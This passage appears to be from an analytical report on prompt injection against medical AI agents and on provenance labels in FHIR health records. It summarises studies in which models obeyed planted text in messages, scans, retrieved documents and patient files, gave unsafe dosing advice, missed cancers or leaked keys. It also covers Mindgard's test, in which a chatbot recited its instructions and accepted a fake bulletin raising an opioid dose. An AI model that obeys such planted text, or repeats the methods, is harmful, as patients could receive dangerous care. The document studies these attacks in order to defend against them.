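Forged reasoning is an unusual attack, so Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts with an ordinary planted command. They kept the command the same and used 212 templates to vary the text around it. Some templates explicitly said the command came from the user, some attributed it to a tool, and some gave no source. The agent, again gpt-oss-20b, had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained the command and the text around it. The researchers measured the user score of the command itself and grouped the attempts by that score. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

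Templates that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. The score might therefore have predicted successful attacks only because it reflected that claim. Ye and colleagues checked with a logistic regression that held the claimed role constant, and the score still predicted success. Their coefficient of 6.01 means that a rise of ten percentage points in the user score went with about 1.8 times the odds of a successful attack.

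The effect of plain claims is a problem for health records, which are full of them. Letters begin with the sender's name, and notes contain phrases like "per cardiology". Such a line is evidence only that somebody typed it, but in this experiment a false one was enough to change how the model represented the text that followed.

### Is it confusion or disobedience?

Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection is mainly a failure of perception, in which the model misidentifies the speaker and therefore obeys the injected text. Other work suggests that this explains much of the problem, but not all of it.

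Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small model. It covered 634 steps at which an agent had just read a planted instruction and a probe had detected the exposure. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still failed to act defensively, so being better at noticing the risk would not have helped.

Tags also influence behaviour more than the probe scores alone would suggest. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in a data format or in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, then compared the results with a version in which both were in the user message. gpt-oss-20b, which seemed to disregard tags in the tomato conversation, followed an instruction 20 percentage points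 more often when it was moved to the system message. The effect was 45 points in Gemma-4-31B and close to zero in the smallest Gemma model. Two Llama models followed the instruction less often when it was in the system message.

The conflicting instructions concerned harmless formatting and came from the system and the user, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat tool output. It does show that developers can make tags influence a model's behavior, and that a clinic can't assume a given model has learned to use them.

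### Newer models

Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies don't provide for their closed models. Ye and colleagues could therefore probe only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). For the GPT-5 family and o4-mini, they measured only how often attacks succeeded. The forged reasoning also worked 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other companies, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2. Those models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

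Ye and colleagues expect newer models to recognise this forgery, as they learned to recognise earlier attacks. A lower success rate might therefore mean only that a model has learned what one attack looks like, without becoming better at telling who wrote a passage.

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI tested two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with an adapted version of the role probes that measured how much a text resembled a system message. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts. They report the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For attacks that succeeded, it was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, and for attacks that failed, 0.63 and 0.76. This is some evidence that the link between confusion and successful attacks appears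 in both models, although it is weak in Gemma. A different signal, how far the model's attention shifts away from its original task, identified successful attacks better, at 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

### False claims in discharge notes

An agent that followed no instructions in the chart could still repeat a false statement from it. In a February 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues compared how often models accepted false medical claims in different kinds of document.

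*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, describes three sets of text. The first consisted of real hospital discharge notes, each with one made-up recommendation that two physicians had inserted. The second consisted of 140 pieces of health misinformation that physicians had picked from more than 760 public forum posts. The third consisted of invented clinical cases, 300 of them according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The team ran 20 models more than 3.4 million times in all, though the press release mentions only nine models and over a million prompts.

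In the basic version of the test, the prompt asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, which an agent summarising a chart usually isn't looking for. They still accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases overall. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that a claim's wording affects whether these models accept it more than its truth does.

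That reading is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. The posts included a recommendation to use garlic rectally, which is easier to reject than advice about milk. A single false sentence may also be harder to spot in a long, otherwise accurate discharge note. And the models accepted few of the false claims in the invented cases, even though physicians had written those too. If a clinical tone were enough to make a model accept a claim, the models should have accepted more of them.

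Another part of the study is a cleaner test because it kept the claim the same and changed how the prompt introduced it. Models accepted the claim more often, both overall and in the discharge notes, when it was introduced as confirmed by "a senior clinician with extensive experience". Introducing it as supported by many people cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. For the forum posts, the clinician's endorsement made no real difference. So a claim of medical authority, which anyone can type, can increase a model's trust in a clinical document.

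The effect of a label probably depends on its content. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) gave models identical answers to judge under different source labels. On a seven-point scale of reliability, the average rating was only about 0.1 points higher with an "own-source" label than with an "other-source" label. When the earlier answer was wrong, the models corrected it every time under both labels. The labels may have had so little effect because they didn't describe the source as senior or expert.

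In Omar's study, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while several other models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. Medical training didn't reliably lower the rate. The strongest current models would probably accept fewer of these claims, since they know more medicine.

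Medical knowledge is less useful against a false statement about a particular patient. A well-informed model can reject cold milk as a treatment for bleeding because the advice is wrong for everyone. But a warfarin dose of 7.5 mg is right for some patients, so only this patient's prescriptions and blood tests could show that it is wrong.

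## What has happened when AI systems read planted text?

Researchers have run many trials in which a medical AI system reads text planted to mislead it. The attacker puts the text either in the user's own message or in data the system reads, such as a scan, a guideline or a field in the patient's file. Only attacks through data test the problem that health records pose, and they usually succeed less often than attacks through the user's message.

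### Attacks through the conversation

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) staged six-turn conversations between a patient and a chatbot. Their 12 scenarios included diabetes, dental pain and nausea in pregnancy. The chatbots were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small commercial models. At the third turn, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message, backed in some scenarios by invented studies or guidelines. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn.

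Each model went through every scenario three times with the planted text and three times without it. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 trials, while the models made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of the 108 control conversations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 trials, but refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 trials.

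In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. This time, code that imitated a malicious browser extension added the hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. Five runs of one scenario are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the best models of the time could fail badly.

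The attacker in this study controls what the user appears to say. Doing the same at a clinic would require tampering with a doctor's browser. Someone who writes a portal message or a referral letter has less influence, because that text reaches the agent as tool output, which developers train models to trust less than the user. The 94% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often text planted in health records would work. Lee and colleagues suggest that text in records could manipulate models in a similar way, but they didn't test it.

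### Instructions inside images

Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists, on a disc or through a server. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether text inside such an image could make a model overlook cancer. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, photographs of skin and slides of tissue. The planted text was an instruction to report a healthy organ. They put it in the prompt, in the image or in the image before it, sometimes in tiny or faint lettering that a person would easily miss.

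All four models in the main experiment date from 2024. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without planted text and 89% with it. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. These figures appear to combine attacks through the prompt with attacks through images, so they don't measure the danger of a doctored scan alone.

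Clusmann and colleagues found that faint or tiny lettering misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as large, clear text did. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers when the text was faint, compared with 69% when it was easy to see. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation didn't protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

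Another experiment, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, found that planted text could make models miss polyps during a colonoscopy. When models were under attack, asking them to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 50% to 37% but raised that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 42% to 67%.

A scanned referral letter is also an image, so an agent that reads the scan directly may pick up faint lettering that the receptionist who filed the letter never noticed.

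### Unsafe advice in retrieved documents

Many medical AI systems search a library for documents relevant to a question and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) introduces a benchmark that puts the same kind of unsafe advice either in the user's question or in one of the retrieved documents, such as a fake guideline update, which lets researchers compare the two routes on the same models.

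The researchers tested 13 open models, all now old. One of them, Qwen-2.5-72B, also graded the harm in every answer, including its own, from 0 to 4. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored 2 or more, and 3 or more counted as serious harm. The table gives results for six of the models without any added defence.

| Model | Serious harm, advice in the question | Serious harm, advice in a document | Successful attacks, advice in a document |
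|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.7% | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 94.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

All 13 models gave seriously harmful answers less often when the advice was in a document. But with documents, each model still gave answers that scored 2 or higher more than half the time. Many of these were moderate failures, such as framing the answer misleadingly or citing the fake source. The four models with the most serious harm from documents had all received extra medical training, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model is safer.

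The scoring makes the exact rates unreliable. The grading model returned a usable verdict only 72.8% of the time, and the researchers counted every unusable verdict as unsafe. If unusable verdicts were more common for attacks in the question, this rule also exaggerates the difference between the routes. The ranking of the models on document attacks also depended on the grader. It stayed similar when Llama-3.1-70B did the grading but changed considerably with Qwen-2.5-32B. The benchmark draws on medical exams and research abstracts rather than patients' charts.

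An older experiment suggests that a document can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, gave agents simulated web pages that described invented health services and products. Agents running DeepSeek-R1 passed the false information on to the user 90% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4o and 30% for Llama 3.2. When a page told the agent to put a particular product first, the attack succeeded in at most 36% of trials. The two tests measured different things, so the comparison is rough.

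### Planted text in the patient's own file

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the record problem. It used a working application that writes reports on hospital visits, some for suspected Covid-19, with fictional patients. Kearns planted text either in the free-text fields of the visit or in the data attached to X-rays in a reference library. He assumed that the attacker could write there through a staff account, a compromised account or another system that feeds the application. An outside record might arrive through such a system.

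Kearns tested 20 attacks for each location, running each one once on five small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. An attack succeeded if the report differed from the normal one in the way the attacker wanted. In the original application, where a single agent had access to every tool, 42% of the attacks in visit fields and 31% of those in X-ray data succeeded. Kearns then rebuilt the application with several agents, each limited to the tools and data it needed, and added a filter for suspicious text. The rates fell to 25% and 10%.

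These averages combine types of attack that had very different results. The new design stopped every attempt to misuse a tool or replace the whole report. But attacks that used the visit fields to change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, compared with 23 of 30 before. Stating a diagnosis is part of the agent's job, so limiting its tools did almost nothing to prevent a wrong one. A warfarin agent would have the same weakness, because an agent allowed to prepare a 5 mg refill can also prepare a 7.5 mg one.

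Kearns points out that an altered report looks like any other report, so the error may affect the patient's care before anyone notices. His results come from one application, small models and attacks he wrote himself. They are still better evidence about agents that read records than a much larger study of chatbots, because he planted the text where such an agent would find it.

### How newer models do

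In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more capable agents in simulated workplaces, including a medical service. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to make each attack work on an agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. The team then replayed the successful attacks on other agents. An attack counted only if a program confirmed that it had fully achieved the harmful goal.

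The table shows the medical results. Each model ran inside a framework, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The attacker was an outsider in the indirect attacks and the user in the direct ones.

| Model and framework | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 19.1% | 30.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 37.5% | 60.4% | 86.1% |
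| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 47.2% | 71.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 48.2% | 43.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 49.1% | 62.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 51.7% | 75.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 62.1% | 61.3% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 65.9% | 81.0% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.5 was the hardest to steer and also did its ordinary work well, so incompetence doesn't explain its low rate of successful attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed just as many tasks but was the easiest to steer, so a clinic can't judge an agent's security by how well it does its ordinary work. Results from other fields may not apply to medicine. Indirect attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25.2% of the time across all 14 domains, about half the rate in medicine.

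The indirect figures probably overstate the risk from text in a record, because they include attacks in which the outsider tampered with the agent's tools or its skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs). Across all domains, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 22.2% of the time when they planted text in the data, and as much as 83.3% of the time when they tampered with these components. However, the attacks weren't tuned to each agent in the table, and attacks adapted to an agent and its defences might succeed more often.

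### Would the agent fetch the text at all?

In most of these experiments, the planted text was certain to reach the model. A system with millions of documents can give the model only a few of them. It typically uses an embedding model, which turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, and ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* is the list for the question and *v* is the list for a document. The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same thing. If the system passes on the top five documents, planted text has no effect unless it is one of them.

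Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often searches retrieve planted text. They tested 100 questions on each of 11 collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and added one planted text per question. Ordinary planted text never reached the top five results. When the researchers put a string of computer-chosen words, about ten tokens long, in front of it, the same text reached the top five almost every time in most collections. The string cost as little as $0.21 per question to produce, and the attacker needed no access to the other documents.

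The attacker had to know roughly what the user would ask, and to know or guess which embedding model the system used. Strings made for a small Qwen model put the planted text in the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Collections with many documents relevant to the question were also harder to attack. But in one test, a user asked a team of GPT-4o agents to summarise emails on a common topic, and a single planted email made them send secret login keys to an outsider in about 80% of trials.

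This barrier may hardly exist for a patient's record. The agent in PhysicianBench searches by patient, date and type of document, so its results can include a false letter filed under the right name, however the letter is worded. An agent that drafts a reply to a portal message has to read that message. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments in which the user asks about the latest email, because this guarantees that the model reads the planted text. Their criticism is fair for a test of web search, but a clinic's agent does answer the latest message. The barrier matters more when an agent searches a library of guidelines or a whole hospital's documents.

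### The altered dose in Doctronic's notes

The best-documented test of a real medical product involved Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions in Utah. Mindgard, a security company that sells AI testing tools, examined Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026 and described the results in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. Its testers attacked the chatbot through conversation, but the resulting false information ended up in a stored note.

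The testers first got the chatbot to recite its roughly 60 pages of standing instructions, and then to accept additions. They supplied a bulletin from a nonexistent regulator. The bulletin raised the standard starting dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, to 30 mg every 12 hours, three times the usual amount. A tester then posed as a patient with back pain and asked only for the standard dose.

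When a user asks to see a physician, the chatbot writes a summary that the physician receives before the appointment. In the test, the summary recommended 30 mg every 12 hours. To a physician, the dose would have looked like the software's own clinical judgment, with no sign that it came from the patient.

Doctronic also stored the summary and added it as medical history to the chatbot's standing instructions in that user's later chats. This gave text from a user's message the developer's authority. When the testers opened a new chat, the false dose was already there, so they didn't have to repeat the attack. Mindgard notes that a user could delete the original chat, which would remove the obvious evidence of where the dose came from.

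The test didn't involve a real consultation or a prescription request, so it doesn't show that a physician would have approved the dose. In Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that the company excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programs and that a licensed physician reviews every prescription outside the Utah program.

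Doctronic and Utah's AI office also said that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one that handles refills. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Pavelle said that the refill system takes medicines from the patient's medical records, can renew only what someone has already prescribed, and can't change a dose. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed.

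If Pavelle's description is right, a user can't raise a dose by arguing with the refill system. But the system's safety then depends more on the accuracy of the records it reads. It also looks for earlier prescriptions in a state database, which gives it some protection against a false entry.

Mindgard reported the problem on January 23. Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket two days later, and closed it again on January 29 after Mindgard wrote that the flaws remained. When Axios published its story in March, the researchers said the flaws were still there. None of the three accounts describes a specific fix.

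### Email, product listings and web pages

Other stores of records, such as inboxes, also accept text from strangers. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw from 2025 that let an attacker extract sensitive data by sending a planted email, without any action by the user. The attacker didn't need an account in the victim's organisation. EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, but a listing doesn't by itself show that a criminal used the flaw.

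A writer may need even less access than that. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a company could write only its own product's listing and knew nothing about the user. The listing contained general instructions to favour the product and connect it with the user's needs. The agent, which ran GPT-5, had legitimate access to the user's private information and used it to give personal reasons for choosing the product. In three test environments, the share of users who chose the product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points.

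The users in that experiment were other language models, so the figures don't predict how people would behave. The method would suit a health record, though. A private clinic could send a factually accurate letter that steers the agent towards the clinic's own follow-up service, and the agent could find reasons to recommend that service in patient history the clinic had never seen.

The best data on how often people plant such text come from the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 typical phrases, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news stories. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Targeted searches for such phrases in two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

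Website owners had placed about 81% of the instructions in the archive on their own sites, often for reasons that had little to do with crime, such as detecting AI programs or keeping them from using the sites' content. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had posted, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other contributions from users. These last two groups most closely resemble third-party text in a record. About 70% of all the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

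In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions rarely worked. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its headings, markup and other structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. This difference could matter for records, because agents often receive notes and scanned letters as plain text.

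The count misses any instruction that avoids the usual phrases, and it would miss a false warfarin dose. We also can't infer much from it about how often people plant text in medical records, where the motives are different and a writer usually needs an account or a fax number to add text. The web data do show that people outside laboratories write instructions for AI systems and hide them from human readers.

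### Has anyone attacked an agent through a patient's record?

None of these studies or reports describes a real attack on an agent through a patient's record. Mindgard's work was a test, and Kearns used fictional patients. In Epic v. Health Gorilla, the plaintiffs allege that companies added useless documents to make themselves look like clinics, which is a different aim from steering an AI agent.

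The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that no attack has happened. An agent that read a planted dose would produce an ordinary-looking summary or refill, and a clinician who caught the mistake would probably blame the software or a careless colleague. The clinic could recognise an attack only if it had kept a copy of what the agent read, found the passage that caused the error and worked out who wrote it.

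## How do health records label authorship, and where are the labels lost?

When a clinic suspects that someone planted a warfarin dose, whether it can find out who wrote it depends on what the record system stored when the text arrived. FHIR, the data standard behind PhysicianBench's search tools, can store authorship information in two places. A short code on an entry can show what kind of author asserted its content. A separate entry, called a Provenance resource, can name the author, time, reason and source.

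Many types of entry also have their own author field, such as the sender of a message, so a record system usually stores some information about who wrote an entry as a whole. That information tends to get lost when somebody scans a letter, copies a sentence or asks software for a summary.

### A code for who asserted the text

Every FHIR entry contains a metadata block, "meta", with a "security" field. John Moehrke co-chairs the security group at HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR. In *How to record that the Patient authored FHIR Resources or elements* (2025), he explains how to record authorship in this field. Software picks a code from a standard list that covers patients, their acquaintances, people who make decisions for them, clinicians, payers, devices, dictation software and artificial intelligence. Other codes grade the content as highly reliable, reliable, uncertain or unreliable.

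With both kinds of code, a shortened entry for the warfarin patient's message would look like this.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Communication",
  "id": "refill-message",
  "meta": {
    "security": [
      { "code": "PATAST", "display": "patient asserted" },
      { "code": "UNCERTREL", "display": "uncertain reliability" }
    ]
  },
  "sender": { "reference": "Patient/p1" },
  "payload": [
    { "contentString": "My cardiologist raised my warfarin to 7.5 mg a day. Please send a refill." }
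  ]
}
```

A clinic could have its software add the patient code to everything that arrives through a patient's portal account. The reliability code is harder to automate because the software cannot check whether the dose is right.

Even the choice of authorship code is debatable here. The patient is requesting their own refill, but is only passing on what a cardiologist supposedly ordered. HL7's list has separate sets of codes for content that someone "asserted" and content that someone "reported", and Moehrke admits he isn't clear about the difference. HL7's guide to these labels, *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy*, notes in a very similar case that a patient's report of an allergy that a provider asserted carries a different weight from a provider's assertion of family history that the patient reported.

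A system could put two codes on the message, patient reported and clinician asserted. Moehrke suggested a similar pairing for readings from patients' own devices in *Security labels*, an online discussion among developers (Mandel and Moehrke, 2021). But with both codes on the message, a program searching for clinician-asserted doses would find the patient's message.

A code can also apply to one field. Suppose a nurse enters the prescription details from the clinic's files and takes only the dose from the patient. The nurse's software can attach the patient code to the dose alone. It then adds another code, PROCESSINLINE, at the top of the entry to signal that some fields have their own labels. Without it, a program would have to check every field of every entry.

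The codes describe a type of author and not a particular one, which limits their use in the warfarin case.

| Text in the record | Likely code | What the code doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own note | Clinician asserted | Which passages the doctor copied from elsewhere |
| The scanned letter | Clinician asserted | Whether the cardiologist really wrote it |
| The outside hospital's summary | Clinician asserted | Which hospital, and who told its staff the dose |
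| The portal message | Patient asserted | Whether a relative typed it |
| A dose that AI software extracted from the letter | AI asserted | Which letter the dose came from |

The clinic's doctor, the supposed cardiologist and the outside hospital all get the same code, because the list has no code for "another organisation". These codes can separate patients from clinicians, but not a clinic's own staff from strangers who present themselves as doctors.

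### The Provenance resource

A Provenance resource can make that distinction because it names people, organisations and documents. Suppose the clinic's software copies the dose from the portal message into a medication entry. The entry's Provenance resource, again shortened, might look like this.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [
    { "reference": "MedicationStatement/warfarin/_history/1" }
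  ],
  "recorded": "2026-12-01T08:20:00-05:00",
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "text": "informant" },
      "who": { "reference": "Patient/p1" }
    },
    {
      "type": { "text": "assembler" },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/portal-software" }
    }
  ],
  "entity": [
    {
      "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "Communication/refill-message" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The target is the first version of the medication entry. If a nurse later changes the dose, that creates a new version, which needs its own Provenance. The two agents (FHIR's word for anyone or anything responsible, not only AI) are the patient who supplied the dose and the software that built the entry. The source is the original message, which a doctor can open to check the wording. The software can also add a reason. If a daughter wrote from her own account, the Provenance could name her and show that she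 was acting for her father.

A Provenance record is much closer to what an investigator needs than the authorship code, but it takes more work to use. The code is stored in the entry itself, while a program has to search separately for the Provenance record. HL7 also limits Provenance to how an entry was created or changed, and a different resource, AuditEvent, covers who used the entry. A clinic tracing a wrong refill would need AuditEvent to learn which entries the agent opened, and Provenance to learn where their contents came from.

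Neither mechanism proves anything about the author, because both record what the sending system supplied. According to HL7's *Security Labels*, the codes work best when all the organisations exchanging data have agreed to respect them. That condition is reasonable among hospitals that know each other. But on a national exchange network, a shell company posing as a clinic could label its filler documents "clinician asserted", and the code would look the same as a real hospital's.

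### A mandatory label for AI

HL7 is stricter about text from AI. The January 2026 ballot draft of its *AI Transparency on FHIR* shows developers how to mark data that AI created or changed, partly so that a clinic can find the affected entries if a model or prompt turns out to be faulty. It lets developers use the AI code, a Provenance resource or both.

*Agents on FHIR* (2026), the software company Health Samurai's account of a meeting on August 6, reports that Moehrke and almost everyone in HL7's online discussion had come to favor making the code compulsory. If the code is optional, a program that finds no code still has to search for a Provenance resource to learn whether AI was involved. HL7's later text requires the code on every entry that AI influenced and leaves Provenance optional.

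The code shows that AI influenced an entry, but not how much of it came from AI or whether a person reviewed it. In September 2025, *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025) distinguished data that an AI created alone, data that an AI suggested and a human approved, and data that a human produced with some help from an AI. The ballot draft included experimental codes to fill such gaps, but HL7 has since removed them. A note that a doctor completely rewrote can therefore have the same label as one that nobody read. In a clinic where software drafts most notes, nearly all of them would have this label, and staff may well stop noticing it.

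The missing details belong in the optional Provenance resource. It can identify the AI system, the prompt, the records the system received and the person who checked the result. It can also link to a model card, a document describing how developers built and tested the model.

The guide was still unpublished in August 2026, when its editors were working through ballot comments and hadn't ruled out another ballot. The later text is numbered 1.0.0 and has a notice saying it is not an authorised publication. HL7 puts that notice on all its working copies, so it doesn't show whether a formal release has followed. HL7's standards are not laws, so a developer has to follow the guide only if a customer, a regulator or another standard requires it.

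### What the rules require for everyone else

HL7's general rules make authorship codes optional for text from patients and outside clinics. American regulation comes closer to requiring author data. For many federal purposes, record software must be certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). The programme requires the software to be able to exchange a list of data called the United States Core Data for Interoperability.

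The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology society, gives January 1, 2026 as the date by which software had to support version 3 of that list. After a lapse in government funding, ONC effectively gave developers until March 1. For provenance, version 3 includes the time of authorship and the author's organisation, but not the author.

CMS, the Medicare agency, argued in a comment to ONC that the time and organisation would mean more if the reader also knew the author, especially as patients and caregivers increasingly add to records. HL7 warned in a separate comment to ONC that patients and caregivers would probably lack the identifiers that clinicians have. ONC added author and author role to version 5, and its definition of an author includes a patient, a device or an outside medical record. That would suit the warfarin case well, but certification doesn't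 require version 5. Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's year-end moves mark a strategic pivot in federal health IT policy* reports that ONC planned to withdraw even its proposal to adopt version 4.

Version 3 is an especially poor fit for portal messages because a patient doesn't write on behalf of an organisation. If the software fills in the clinic's name, the message looks as if the clinic wrote it.

ONC, meanwhile, proposed removing two related requirements in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), one on security tags in care summaries and one on capturing information from patients. Neither required an authorship code that stays with a patient's words, so removing them would make little difference to this problem. The final rule of October 2026 cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It also ended a requirement for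 AI model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). HL7's guide has a place for a model card, but ONC no longer requires American developers to write one.

Policy is making author data more important. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants future FHIR connections to "move beyond read-only interactions". This would let more outside software write to records as well as read them.

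### Does anyone fill the labels in?

No one seems to have published a count of how many entries in working health records have an authorship code or a detailed Provenance resource. Indirect evidence suggests that few clinics can rely on these labels.

Health Samurai's account describes one live use of the AI guide, in two German medical practices with about ten doctors. Malte Sussdorff's software transcribes what the doctor dictates, hides the patient's identity, has a language model suggest entries and saves them with Provenance once the doctor approves. Before the August meeting, it didn't add the AI code. Sussdorff said the feature took about an hour of work with an AI agent and then a day of implementation. This is one developer's report on his own product, but it suggests that technical difficulty isn't what keeps larger vendors from doing the same.

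Software can also support Provenance without supporting its most useful part, the link to a source document. The *Implementation Guide* from athenahealth, an American record vendor, marks the organisation that transmitted the data as something its software must support, but does not mark the link that way. A clinic receiving the warfarin dose might learn who sent it last without learning which letter it came from.

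Developers have disagreed about whether the label should last. In the 2021 discussion, Josh Mandel, who was working on ways for patients' apps to write to records, said that record systems were "free to strip these tags downstream as they see fit". Paul Church, describing the thinking at Google, treated "totally unvetted patient input" as a stage in a workflow, so the tag could change after someone had checked the data. This makes sense for managing a queue of unchecked messages, but a nurse who accepts a message into the chart may have confirmed only that it belongs to the right patient. The patient is still the source of any dose it mentions. HL7's current guidance is that recipients should carry security labels forward "as appropriate", which allows either practice.

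### How a letter acquires the clerk's name

When a cardiologist's letter arrives by fax or post, a clerk scans it and files it under the patient's name. The record system logs which account uploaded the file and when. The cardiologist's name is only in the scanned image, so the system can't use it until someone types it in or software extracts it. If neither happens, a search may list the clerk as the author, or no author. It may also show the scan date, so an eight-month-old letter can appear to be the most recent information on the patient's dose.

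Provenance has separate roles for the person who entered a document and the person who wrote it, so a careful clinic can record both. But the clerk would still be copying a name from a letterhead. Recording that name makes the letter easier to find, but no more likely to be genuine. A forger's invented practice would appear in the same field as real ones.

The next loss occurs when software turns the scan into structured data. HL7's ballot draft includes an example in which a clinic receives a PDF with a patient's HbA1c result, a measure of average blood sugar. An AI reads the PDF and creates entries for the patient and the result, all with the AI code. The code correctly warns readers that the AI may have misread the number, but not that the PDF itself came from outside and could be false.

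A link to the PDF would solve that, and a standard for it exists. *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction (mXDE)* requires the Provenance for extracted data to identify exactly one source document and the software that did the extraction. A doctor who doubts the 7.5 mg in the medication list could then open the letter in one step, instead of guessing which of the patient's documents the dose came from.

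### How a patient's claim becomes a clinician's

Most of the text in a hospital note may be copied or imported from elsewhere. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, studied 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco. The hospital's software recorded how each character entered the note. On average, clinicians typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36% from other parts of the record, such as medication lists and test results.

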